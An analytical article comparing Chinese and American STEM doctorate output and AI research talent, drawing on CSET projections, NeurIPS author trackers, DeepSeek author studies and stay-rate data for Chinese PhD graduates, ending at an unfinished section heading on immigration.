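# Does China's larger output of STEM PhDs give it a decisive AI talent edge?

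## How many STEM doctorates China and the United States award, and how well they train

China awards more doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) than any other country. It overtook the United States in 2007, and the gap has widened considerably over the past decade. People with doctorates lead much of the research behind artificial intelligence (AI) and teach future researchers, so the gap has become part of the debate over which country will lead in AI. Some analysts think China's larger numbers will eventually prove decisive. Others give more weight to the quality of training, the American ability to attract foreign scientists, or how fast a country can spread AI throughout its economy.

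A decisive talent edge would be large enough to settle which country leads in AI, regardless of chips, money and other inputs. A lead in graduates falls some way short of that. The graduates need good training, and some of them have to reach the top of AI research. They also have to settle in the country that hopes to benefit from them, which may not be where they studied, and employers there have to put them to use. A lead can grow or shrink at each of these four stages.

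### The 2021 projection

*China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), projected that Chinese universities would award 77,179 STEM doctorates in 2025, nearly twice the 39,959 it projected for American universities. The arithmetic behind the projection is simple enough to redo.

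The projection for China starts from the number of students who enter doctoral programmes, which the Ministry of Education publishes each year. From 2015 to 2019, universities awarded about 93 STEM doctorates for every 100 students who had entered six years earlier. In 2019, 83,134 students entered, and multiplying that number by the ratio (slightly under 0.93 before rounding) gives 77,179 graduates in 2025. Those students had already enrolled when the paper came out, so this half of the projection involved less guesswork than forecasts usually do.

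The US government publishes no matching count of entrants, so the US projection is an extrapolation from a survey of graduate schools, which showed new enrolments in STEM doctoral programmes growing by 2.85% a year in the late 2010s. If the number of graduates grows at the same pace six years later, it rises from 33,759 in 2019 to 33,759 × 1.0285⁶, or 39,959, in 2025. International students earned about 42% of American STEM doctorates in the 2010s. If that share holds, 23,256 of the 2025 graduates would be domestic students.

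China's output has closely followed government policy. In 2000 China awarded half as many STEM doctorates as the United States. Between 2003 and 2007 the government set up more than 1,300 new doctoral programmes, and annual STEM doctorates rose from 13,859 to 30,340. Officials then slowed the expansion to focus on quality, but later sped it up again. The education ministry roughly doubled its spending on higher education between 2012 and 2021, and STEM intake rose by nearly 40% in the three years to 2019.

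### What counts as STEM

Statistical agencies define STEM differently, and the ratio of Chinese to US doctorates depends heavily on the definition. Zwetsloot and colleagues ran their projection under several definitions.

| Doctorates counted | China, 2025 | United States, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM with health sciences | 77,179 | 39,959 | 1.9 |
| STEM without health sciences | 59,053 | 35,622 | 1.7 |
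| Science and engineering, with social sciences | 61,326 | 49,538 | 1.2 |
| STEM with health sciences, US domestic graduates only | 77,179 | 23,256 | 3.3 |

The health sciences make up about 18,000 of the projected Chinese total and about 4,300 of the American one. China's "medicine" category includes research fields such as epidemiology and pharmacology as well as some clinical degrees and Chinese medicine, and the ministry does not report these separately. Few health science graduates will work on AI, so the ratio without them, 1.7, is a better starting point than 1.9.

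The ratio of 1.2, which suggests near parity, needs the most care. It follows the practice of the National Science Board, which governs the US National Science Foundation. The American count adds psychology and the social sciences, which produced nearly 10,000 doctorates in 2019, and keeps the medical sciences, while the Chinese count adds only economics and drops medicine. The National Science Board's *Considerations for International Comparisons of S&E Doctoral Degrees* (2023) explains that the Board does not treat practitioners' medical degrees as science and engineering, though it grants that many Chinese recipients may have research experience. If China's medical doctorates are restored, so that both counts include health, the ratio returns to about 1.6. Even then, the Chinese count omits political scientists and sociologists, because the ministry classifies them under "law".

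The 3.3 figure excludes foreigners from the American count but includes them in the Chinese one, where they made up about 7% of doctoral enrolment in 2018. It fairly describes what would happen if the United States stopped keeping its foreign graduates, but it describes the present poorly because most have historically stayed. Many of these graduates are Chinese. The National Science Board counted 5,600 Chinese citizens on temporary visas among the roughly 41,000 people who earned American science and engineering doctorates in 2021.

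### How the projection turned out

China and the United States both seem to have awarded fewer STEM doctorates in 2022 than projected. The headline projection was 55,396 for China and 36,728 for the United States. *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives the first figures for that year as 50,970 and 33,820.

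But the two sources count different things. ITIF's Chinese figures for 2000 and 2007 match, after rounding, those in the series that excludes health sciences. The projection for 2022 in that series was 43,140, which China exceeded by 18%. The American figure was slightly above the corresponding projection of 33,020, but this comparison is looser because ITIF's earlier American figures don't exactly match either series.

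Under the wider definition, the number of Chinese doctorates also exceeded the projection. *International Comparisons and Global Competitiveness*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US government's statistical agency for science, puts Chinese doctorates in science and engineering at 53,385 in 2022, again 18% more than the projected 45,153. Both this count and the narrower one rest on data from the Chinese authorities, so the second adds little independent confirmation. The excess grew from 3% in 2020 to 8% in 2021 and 18% in 2022, by which time China had reached a level projected for between 2023 and 2024.

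The six-year lag is a likely cause of the excess. Zwetsloot and colleagues noted that most Chinese doctoral students reportedly finish in three to five years, and warned that their estimates might be conservative for that reason. The lag would hardly matter if intake were steady, but Chinese intake began to climb steeply around 2017, and students from these larger cohorts who finish in four or five years enter the graduate count sooner than projected. Some of the excess may therefore reflect earlier graduation rather than additional graduates.

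The same two sources also disagree about when China took the lead on this wider definition. NCSES dates it to 2019, while CSET projected that the United States would stay ahead until 2023. Both use the same Chinese figure for 2019, 41,890. The American figure is 41,333 in the data the United States reports to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 43,398 in the domestic database that CSET used. This 5% difference in the American count shifts the date by four years, which is a reason not to put much weight on any particular year.

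The internationally comparable series ends in 2022, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), but China and the United States each have newer figures. China's official statistical communiqué on education, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), reports 112,900 doctoral graduates across all fields in 2025. The total was 66,176 in 2020, according to the Ministry of Education's *2020-2021学年初全国各级各类学历教育学生情况* (2021).

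The communiqué does not split the 112,900 by subject, so the STEM figure can only be estimated roughly. In 2019, STEM fields accounted for 79% of Chinese doctorates. If that share held, China awarded about 89,000 STEM doctorates in 2025, well above the projected 77,179. The projection would be too high only if the share had fallen below 68%, and it never fell below 71% between 2010 and 2019, so the projection was very probably too low. However, the new total may include more professional doctorates, which prepare people for practice in a field more than for research, and the communiqué does not count these separately.

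U.S. universities awarded 45,929 doctorates in science and engineering in 2024, including social and health sciences, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. Citizens and permanent residents earned 27,204 of them and temporary visa holders 16,738; the rest did not report their citizenship. The total is only 12.8% higher than in 2014, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reimagining STEM Doctoral Training* (2026). If American STEM output reached its projected level in 2025, the ratio of Chinese to American doctorates, with health sciences included, was closer to 2.2 than 1.9.

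The United States has also lost its lead in doctorates across all subjects. In 2019 it still awarded more than China (73,052 against 62,578) because so many of its students were in education, the humanities and other fields outside STEM. China's total of 112,900 is far above both the 2019 US figure and the 58,131 US research doctorates that NCSES counted, on a narrower basis, for 2024.

Enrolment figures give no sign that the gap is about to close. Chinese universities admitted 116,047 doctoral students in 2020 and 201,600 in 2025. Huanqiu's *教育事业高质量发展扎实推进* reported that their total doctoral enrolment rose from 466,549 in 2020 to 612,500 in 2023, and by 2025 it had reached 753,600. American doctoral enrolment in science, engineering and health grew by 10%, from 283,335 in 2020 to 312,148 in 2024, according to NCSES's *Enrollment of master's students and doctoral students in science, engineering,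 and health*.

Applied to the 2025 intake, CSET's method projects 175,000 to 187,000 Chinese doctorates of all kinds around 2031, based on the 87 to 93 graduates per 100 entrants that CSET found across groups of fields. When CSET's own projection came out, Zwetsloot told Axios, in *China's STEM Ph.D. push*, that he saw no reason to expect a slowdown after 2025 if China kept investing at the same scale. So far he has been right. In the United States, some universities have cut or paused admissions to science graduate programmes because they are unsure of federal research money, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

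ITIF attributes China's larger output of STEM doctorates partly to its population, which is about four times America's. The United States still awarded more than two and a half times as many STEM doctorates per head in 2022. That lead helps little in a contest between countries, where the total matters, and it suggests that China has room to grow.

### Computing alone

In all these totals, a doctorate in soil science counts as much as one in machine learning. It would be better to compare doctorates in AI, or at least in computer science.

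NCSES reports that the number of US doctorates in computer and information sciences rose by 296, or 11%, between 2023 and 2024, which implies a total of roughly 3,000. The number grew by 50% over the decade from 2014, according to the National Science Board. Computing depends far more on foreign students than American science as a whole does. Temporary visa holders earned 61% of the 2024 computing doctorates, compared with 38% across all of science, and only 1,103 of the computing graduates were citizens or permanent residents.

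China's official statistics count computing as part of engineering, so the closest possible comparison combines the two fields in both countries. According to NCSES, engineering, including computing, accounted for 36.6% of all Chinese doctorates in 2022. In the United States, engineering accounted for 15.6% and computing for 3.5%. These shares work out to about 30,000 doctorates in the combined fields in China and about 15,000 in the United States.

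China's lead is two to one in this group of fields, compared with 1.5 to one across STEM without health sciences in the same year. The Chinese system is most concentrated in engineering, some of which (chips, robotics, control systems) is close to AI. But the official series do not show how many of the 30,000 studied computing, which is the figure most needed to assess the argument. If Chinese engineering leans towards construction, materials and machinery, the lead in AI-related doctorates could be much smaller than two to one, though it could also be larger.

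### How good is the training?

Graduate counts would be misleading if many Chinese degrees were weak. To examine this, Zwetsloot and colleagues first looked at which universities award the degrees. The Chinese government lists 42 universities as "Double First Class", and they receive a large share of central funding for education and research. The 36 in the upper tier awarded 43% of all Chinese doctorates in 2019. Universities run by the central government, a larger group that includes the elite ones, awarded 79%. Local and private universities, where average quality is lower, awarded the rest. These shares cover all subjects because the data do not separate out STEM.

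China's better universities, those run by the central government, took in 34% more doctoral students in 2019 than in 2015 and accounted for about 65% of the total increase. But they were producing about 80% of graduates, so the weaker universities were growing faster and average quality was slipping. The elite universities' share of graduates also fell, from 46% in 2015 to 43% in 2019. The decline in quality was mild at that point, but total output has since risen by 80%, and the more recent figures do not show which universities the additional students attended.

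A harsh way to adjust for quality is to count only doctorates from China's 36 elite universities. Assuming the average STEM share applied to them, these universities produced about 21,000 STEM doctorates in 2019, well short of the 33,759 from all American universities. If they still awarded 43% of China's doctorates in 2025, the same calculation gives about 38,000, close to the projected total for all American universities. The true figure may be lower, because the elite share has probably fallen somewhat. Even so, six years of growth have greatly weakened the usual objection about quality. A sceptic would now have to discount more than half of China's STEM doctorates, while counting every American one, to erase China's lead in numbers.

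However, membership of an elite list is weak evidence of how well a university trains its doctoral students. In 2020, the Shanghai Ranking placed 36 of the 42 universities in the world's top 500, including 21 in the top 200. But a ranking describes the institution and gives little information about what its doctoral students learn.

Research output has a similar weakness as a measure of training, since it reflects the work of established scientists as well as recent graduates. The evidence is also mixed. Zwetsloot and colleagues cited work in which authors based in China had already passed those in the United States in their share of the most-cited papers in several subfields of AI. Using 2022 data, the National Science Board found that American authors still had the higher share of highly cited articles in computer and information sciences as a whole. Both findings may be true, since AI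 is only one part of computing.

Another way to judge the training is by the jobs graduates take. If most of them did no research, that might mean their training was poor. Zwetsloot and colleagues mention studies in which a majority of Chinese doctoral graduates end up in jobs with little or no research and development. The one they cite, from Peking University in 2019, supports a narrower claim, that about two-thirds of the graduates who worked in the private sector had such jobs. It is also unclear how representative that study was.

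This figure is also hard to interpret, because the programmes may fail to teach what companies need, or companies may not yet have enough research for so many people to do. The American figure is not obviously better, since fewer than half of people with US doctorates work in research and development. Unemployment rates are just as hard to interpret. A Chinese recruitment firm found that 11.2% of new doctoral graduates were still looking for work around graduation in 2020, compared with 27.9% of those with undergraduate degrees, but 2020 was the first year of the pandemic.

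Education experts in China have also warned that "blind" expansion of postgraduate numbers would devalue the degrees, as Global Times reported in *China had 3.65 million graduate students on campus in 2022*. In October 2024 the central leadership issued a policy on doctoral education, which Qilu Evening News summarised in *提升博士专业学位授权点占比* (2024). The policy calls for further growth in step with quality, a larger share of professional doctoral programmes, and stricter procedures for moving weak students out.

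If universities act on that last instruction, fewer than 93 in 100 entrants will finish, and the projection of 175,000 or more doctorates around 2031 will be too high. Those who do graduate should be better on average. Awarding more professional doctorates would instead keep the total rising while adding fewer people trained to do original research, the skill that matters most at the top of the AI field.

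## Where leading AI researchers were educated and where they work

Few people with a STEM doctorate ever do leading AI research, so PhD totals can't show which country has more leading AI researchers. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a yearly AI conference that rejects about three-quarters of the papers it receives. Several teams have looked up where researchers with accepted papers studied and where they now work. In 2022 more of these researchers worked in the United States than in China, but by 2025 China was ahead.

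### How the trackers count

MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that closed in 2025, published the first Global AI Talent Tracker in 2020. It sampled 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference and recorded where they had studied and where they worked at the time (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The tracker treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), an earlier study of the 2018 conference, acknowledged that this method is imperfect because someone who grew up in China but took a first degree in the United States usually counts as American. It also assigned people to the country where their employer has its headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. If the later trackers kept that rule, they slightly understate how many people work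 in China.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for the 2022 conference. NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, so MacroPolo described the authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. That label is loose because an acceptance rate describes papers, not researchers. The group has also become much less exclusive, with NeurIPS accepting 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025.

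The 2025 figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which its China centre published in September 2026. The study covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the data came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit NeurIPS papers and enter their own career histories. AI coding tools helped process the records, and people checked the results.

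With so many authors, chance should move the shares by only about a percentage point. But MacroPolo drew its 2022 sample at random, while the 2025 study followed only authors with full career histories. If, say, students in China fill in their profiles more thoroughly than staff at American companies, the 2025 study will overstate China's share however large its sample is.

The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* also analyzed the same conference, applying MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

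| NeurIPS authors | Carnegie Endowment, 2022 | Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | The Economist, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| Retention rate (those with a Chinese first degree who work in China) | 57% | 69% | 68% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% | 32% |

Chance alone would not easily produce the six-point gap in the first row, so the choice of authors probably affected the Carnegie figures. China still leads by workplace in both samples, by about five points in the random one and about six in the other.

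### Why China's share rose

The share of researchers working in China depends mainly on the share who took their first degree there and the share of those graduates who now work there. By the author's calculation from Carnegie's figures, the product of these two shares was 26% in 2022 (0.46 × 0.57) and 39% in 2025 (0.57 × 0.69).

Of the 13-point gain, about 6 points come from the larger number of Chinese-origin researchers (0.11 × 0.57) and 5.5 from higher retention (0.12 × 0.46). The remaining point or so comes from applying the higher retention rate to the additional researchers. Either change alone would have left China at about 32%, just under the American 34%. With lower retention, the American share would probably have been higher, because many of those who left China would have gone to the United States.

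The products fall slightly short of the published workplace shares, which The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives as 27.1% and 40.6%. The difference is people who work in China but took their first degree elsewhere, who made up only about 3% of the leading researchers in China in 2025. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants over the past two years but still has trouble attracting foreigners.

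The United States, by contrast, keeps 89% of the researchers who took their first degree there, but they are only 13% of the total. Those who stay are therefore about 12% of all authors, or roughly a third of those who work in the United States. The other two-thirds took their first degree abroad, many of them in China. The Economist found that about 35% of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, as many as had an American one. The Carnegie figure may be higher, because Carnegie reports a rise of four points since 2022, when the share was 38% according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

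On balance, researchers still move from China to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures are almost certainly career totals rather than one year's migration, so someone who left China fifteen years ago counts as much as someone who left last year. The sample size was 10,280, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). Subtracting the share with a first degree in each country from the share working there, and multiplying by 10,280, gives a gain of about 2,180 for the United States and a loss of about 1,690 for China, which match the published figures allowing for rounding.

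The same study counted 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. Part of that imbalance is because there are more than four times as many Chinese-origin researchers overall, but a Chinese-origin researcher was still about seven times as likely to work in the United States as a US-origin researcher was to work in China.

First degrees are an awkward measure for a debate about doctorates. The closest evidence on doctorates is where researchers went for further study. About three-fifths of the Chinese-origin authors in The Economist's sample stayed in China. MacroPolo found that 35% of Chinese-origin authors at the 2018 conference had done so, while nearly 60% had gone to American graduate schools, though it had traced only 69 people. The increase is consistent with China's expanded doctoral programmes producing researchers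 good enough for NeurIPS, but tighter American visa rules would also raise the share staying in China.

The Economist also projected that, if the past decade's trend continues, top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028. In the Carnegie figures, the ratio roughly doubled from about 0.6 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025, so another three years at that pace would be enough. China's share has some room to grow. If China matched the American retention rate of 89% and its share of first degrees stayed at 57%, about half of all NeurIPS authors would work there. For the ratio to reach two to one, the American share would still have to fall to about a quarter.

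### What a count of authors leaves out

The trackers count every author on a paper equally, but China's numbers don't depend on junior names at the end of long author lists. The Economist found that in 2025, for the first time, more NeurIPS papers had lead authors in China than in America or in Europe.

Equal weight is a bigger problem at the very top. MacroPolo also looked at roughly the top 2% of researchers, and in 2022 far more of them still worked in the United States than in any other country. In 2018, ten of the 113 authors whose papers NeurIPS had picked for oral presentation were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one. The 2025 headline figures don't separate out such a group. KrASIA reported that a researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of that year's top papers, which is a sign of change, but one paper isn't enough to show whether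 the American lead has survived.

The Carnegie Endowment stresses that repeating the same count at one conference every three years allows fair comparisons over time. This is true only if publishing habits stay the same, and they probably haven't. The Economist warned that Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion and that China's open-source culture may encourage publication, while America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive company laboratories. Some of the fall in the American share could therefore be due to researchers who stopped publishing.

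Google ranked first among institutions in 2022 but had lost the top place to Peking University by 2025, which could mean that it has fewer leading researchers or that it publishes less of their work. Another count of the 2025 papers, which KrASIA cites, gives a different ranking, with Tsinghua University first, Google second and Peking University third.

China's lead of 6.4 points among 25,677 authors amounts to about 1,600 people. To erase it, American companies would need about that many more unpublished researchers of NeurIPS standard than Chinese companies have. That number is large but not far-fetched. The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, although that list includes marketing and design staff, and some of the researchers on it may publish at NeurIPS.

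### Influential papers and leading models

Comparing highly cited papers is one way round these problems, but the evidence is mixed, as the National Science Board's figures for computer science and CSET's for parts of AI showed. The most famous paper is hard to assign to either country. It introduced ResNet, a method for training very deep neural networks, and is the most cited research paper of this century, according to the news site 凤凰网. Kaiming He, who took his first degree at Tsinghua, wrote it with colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. He now has a permanent post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind. The paper counts for China by where he comes from and where the laboratory is, and for the United States by where Microsoft has its headquarters and where he works now.

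Leading AI models are clearer evidence of which country is ahead, and they favour the United States. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, estimated that American models were about six months ahead in a December 2025 interview, published as CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He said China was "way ahead" on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

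Newer Chinese models have come close to the best American ones. The think tank CFR reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek said its V4 model of April 2026 rivalled the leading closed American systems on major benchmarks. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) noted that observers had ranked Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July, alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. But in September the Carnegie Endowment still described American laboratories as going first and Chinese ones as following closely.

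China leads in NeurIPS authors but not yet in models. The author count may overstate China's strength, or talent may take several years to affect products. Chips and money also matter, and Huang thought the United States was several generations ahead in chips. We can't tell from the models alone which explanation matters most, but they are evidence against the idea that having more top researchers is enough by itself.

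### The DeepSeek studies

DeepSeek became the main example in the debate over AI talent after its R1 model unsettled American technology investors in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, a free database of publications, for the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers and found institutional records for 201. Of these, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Another 49 had an American affiliation at some point, and 31 of them had spent just one year in the United States.

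The Hoover Institution (2026) updated the study in June 2026. By then, DeepSeek had published seven papers with 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only in China, down from 55.2% a year earlier. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

People have drawn different lessons from this. Zegart and Johnston saw a challenge to American leadership that chip export controls alone couldn't solve, and Rogelberg (2026) repeated in Fortune their description of a "one-way knowledge transfer" in China's favour. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* stresses independence from America, and describes the DeepSeek team as "entirely educated in China". That goes further than the Hoover data support, because about a quarter of the authors had American ties. But the description may well be true of R1's core contributors, since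 The Economist found that none of them held a foreign degree.

The Hoover data also have problems. The American institutions listed for DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas and the drug companies Pfizer, Amgen and Otsuka. Dejian Yang, a core contributor to R1, is listed at the British arm of Pharmaron, another drug-industry company. Some AI researchers do work in medicine, but OpenAlex more likely merged the records of different people with the same name, an easy mistake with common Chinese names.

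The 2026 update gives another reason for doubt. In both years, 31 people had appeared on every DeepSeek paper, so they should be the same people. In 2025, 14 of the 28 with known affiliations had purely Chinese careers. A year later, only ten of the 31 did. It seems unlikely that four of them had acquired foreign careers in the meantime while still working on DeepSeek's papers, and more likely that the database changed.

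Merged records would add foreign affiliations that don't exist, so the true share of purely Chinese careers could be higher than 55%. They would also add other people's papers and citations, which may partly explain why the authors with American ties look the most accomplished in the group. But OpenAlex can miss a degree abroad if the student published nothing there, so the true share could also be lower.

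Of the 197 people listed on the paper for DeepSeek's V3 model, 30 worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance, so not all of them are researchers. One company also can't represent a whole industry. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 and then returned to China, according to The Straits Times.

### "50 percent of the world's AI researchers"

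The best-known claim about China's share comes from Huang, who told a Washington forum in spring 2025 that "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese" (quoted in Ynetnews, *Nvidia CEO warns U.S. falling behind China in AI race*). He repeated it almost word for word in the December interview with CSIS. In between, Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that about half of the world's AI researchers are *in* China, which is a different claim. Huang had a commercial interest, since he was arguing that American companies should be able to compete in the Chinese market.

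Between 51% and 57% of NeurIPS authors earned their first degree in China, which is consistent with his own wording. Only 37% to 41% work there, so the version in Fortune is inaccurate for this group.

Huang spoke of all AI researchers, not just those who publish at one selective conference. The data company Digital Science has tried to count everyone active in the field. It finds 51,000 AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网, and The Economist reports that China's total exceeds those of America, Britain and Europe combined. China has half the world's AI researchers only if there are no more than 102,000 worldwide. That is possible, but it depends on how many there are in countries such as India, Japan and South Korea.

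Digital Science's figures put China ahead of the United States by 3.6 to one, compared with 1.2 to one among NeurIPS authors and roughly two to one in STEM doctorates. Of the three counts, Digital Science's has the lowest entry standard and shows the largest Chinese lead. Other counts may show no lead. A United Nations agency and the Chinese firm Dongbi produced a report based on high-quality publications from 2015 to 2024, in which China was still "closing in on the U.S.", in the words of TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025).

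Daniel Hook, who runs Digital Science, told The Economist that China was creating a "high-quality, highly trained workforce", but a headcount doesn't measure quality. In July 2026, Huang told Bloomberg that China may train more AI specialists each year than all other countries combined, according to IT之家's *黄仁勋：中国AI注定崛起，原因只有一个* (2026). China's official degree statistics can't confirm this because they don't separate computing from the rest of engineering.

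China's AI research workforce is young. In Digital Science's count, students make up 47% of active AI researchers in China, against about 30% in the West. If students are excluded from both countries' totals, and the Western share is assumed to apply to the United States, China's lead falls to about 2.8 researchers to one. Many of the students in China have yet to decide where they will work.

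## Whether Chinese PhD graduates stay in the United States, and the dispute over US visa and security rules

Most Chinese students who earn PhDs in the United States stay there. Of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019, 83% still lived in the country in 2023. Some analysts therefore see immigration as the main American answer to China's larger output of PhDs. Others worry about relying on a rival's citizens, or about what those citizens might take back to China, and the US government has made it harder for some Chinese citizens to come.

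### How many graduates stay

A stay rate is the share of a group of foreign graduates who still live in the United States a set number of years later. The latest official figures are in NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025). Of the 44,450 people on temporary visas who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019, 32,650 (73%) lived in the United States in 2023. A later table, NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), uses the same survey but adds fields of study and a ten-year rate.

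| Group | Still in the US after about 5 years (2017–19 graduates) | Still in the US after about 10 years (2012–14 graduates) |
|---|---|---|
| All temporary visa holders | 73% | 68% |
| China | 83% | 85% |
| India | 86% | 75% |
| South Korea | 50% | 45% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences | 75% | 76% |
| Engineering | 80% | 71% |

The two columns describe different people, so China's higher ten-year rate doesn't mean anyone came back. NCSES has no separate rate for AI, and the closest field is computer and mathematical sciences. An older CSET study of AI graduates alone found that about 80% of the international students stayed, according to Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019).

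The five-year stay rate for Chinese graduates has drifted down from above 90% for those who graduated in the early 2000s to 88% for the 2015–17 group, according to NCSES (2024). But the ten-year rate rose from 81% to 85% between the same two editions of the data, so it's hard to say how much of the decline is real.

Rates for single fields are even less reliable. Huxiu's *两个数字都是真的* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, argued that many computing graduates leave the United States six to ten years after graduating. The 2024 edition seemed to support this, with 79% of computing and mathematics graduates still in the country after five years and only 63% after ten. In the 2026 edition, the ten-year rate is 13 points higher and the gap has disappeared. That rise probably owes more to sampling error, or to a change in how NCSES classifies fields, than to a sudden change in behaviour.

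For newer graduates, only stated plans are available. NCSES's *Intention to stay in the U.S. after doctorate receipt* (2024) reports that 76.2% of visa holders who finished in 2023 intended to stay, the highest share since at least 2017. Plans have been a fair guide in the past. About 72% of the 2017–19 graduates said they would stay and 73% did, although the figures for intentions also include graduates outside science and engineering.

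The official survey samples only about a tenth of past graduates, and those living abroad are less likely to answer. To avoid these problems, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, matched American STEM dissertations from 1980 to 2019 with the graduates' later papers. They counted a move to a foreign institution as leaving the country. About 10% of graduates had left within five years and 25% within fifteen. Among those with AI-related dissertations, 20% to 30% had left within fifteen years.

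Those percentages cover American as well as foreign graduates. If everyone who left had been foreign, about a quarter of foreign graduates would have left within five years and about half within fifteen. The five-year estimate fits the official figure of 27%. These are upper limits, since some Americans also move abroad, but they suggest that a five-year rate misses a good deal of later movement. The method covers only people with at least five linked publications, so it can't follow an engineer who joins a company and stops publishing.

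### Following 100 leading researchers

Leading Chinese AI researchers have stayed in the United States at least as often as Chinese doctoral graduates in general. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 NeurIPS sample who had a first degree from China and were working or studying at an American institution at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

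Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still in doctoral or postdoctoral posts. With a sample of only 100 people, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. Even at 79%, few would have left during a period that included a pandemic and a sharp worsening of US-China relations.

The ten who went to China are a small group, but most took influential positions. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Moonshot's Yang Zhilin.

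A follow-up like this can't show what new graduates will do. Everyone in it had already reached the United States and published at a leading conference by 2019, so it excludes people who went home straight after a doctorate before then and people who arrived later. Many of the 100 now have senior jobs, which give them stronger reasons to stay than a student has who finishes in 2026 and still needs a work visa.

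In 2019, 56% of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China worked at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. By 2025, about 69% worked in China. If a tenth of those in America had moved back, as in the follow-up, China's share would have risen by less than six points, to about 43%. Most of the rise must therefore have come from researchers who were new to the conference. Some of them had returned soon after studying abroad, but many had never left China.

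### China's 94% return ratio

A much-shared chart from The Economist seems to contradict this, showing a return rate of around 90% for Chinese students abroad. The 2025 figure comes from China's education ministry. Huxiu explained that it is the number of people who came back that year (535,600) divided by the number who left to study abroad (570,600), which gives 94%.

That ratio compares two different groups, because most people who returned in 2025 had left several years earlier. If 600,000 students leave each year and 90% eventually return, 540,000 come back each year. If departures then fall to 500,000, the ratio rises to 108%, even though students are no more likely to return. Huxiu guessed that tracking the same students over time would show 85% to 88% returning.

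The larger difference is that the ministry counts students at every level and in every country, many of whom take a short master's course. Chinese citizens earn only about 5,300 American science and engineering doctorates a year, less than 1% of the number who leave China to study each year. Even if all these graduates stayed in the United States for life, the national ratio would barely change. Most Chinese students who go abroad return home, even though most of those who earn American doctorates do not.

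Established scientists are also returning to China in growing numbers. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes a study of more than 600,000 papers in selective journals. The study used names to guess scientists' ethnicity and looked for people whose affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. It found 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Of the nearly 10,000 found in total, more than half came from the United States.

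The journals cover chemistry, physics and the life sciences, so the count doesn't directly measure AI. Because it's a count and not a rate, it would also have grown somewhat anyway as more Chinese scientists worked abroad. The most useful finding is that scientists in China who wrote a paper with a returnee saw their own citation scores rise by about 8% that year and 15% three years later. If AI works in a similar way, people like Yang contribute more to China than a headcount shows.

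### Immigration as America's edge

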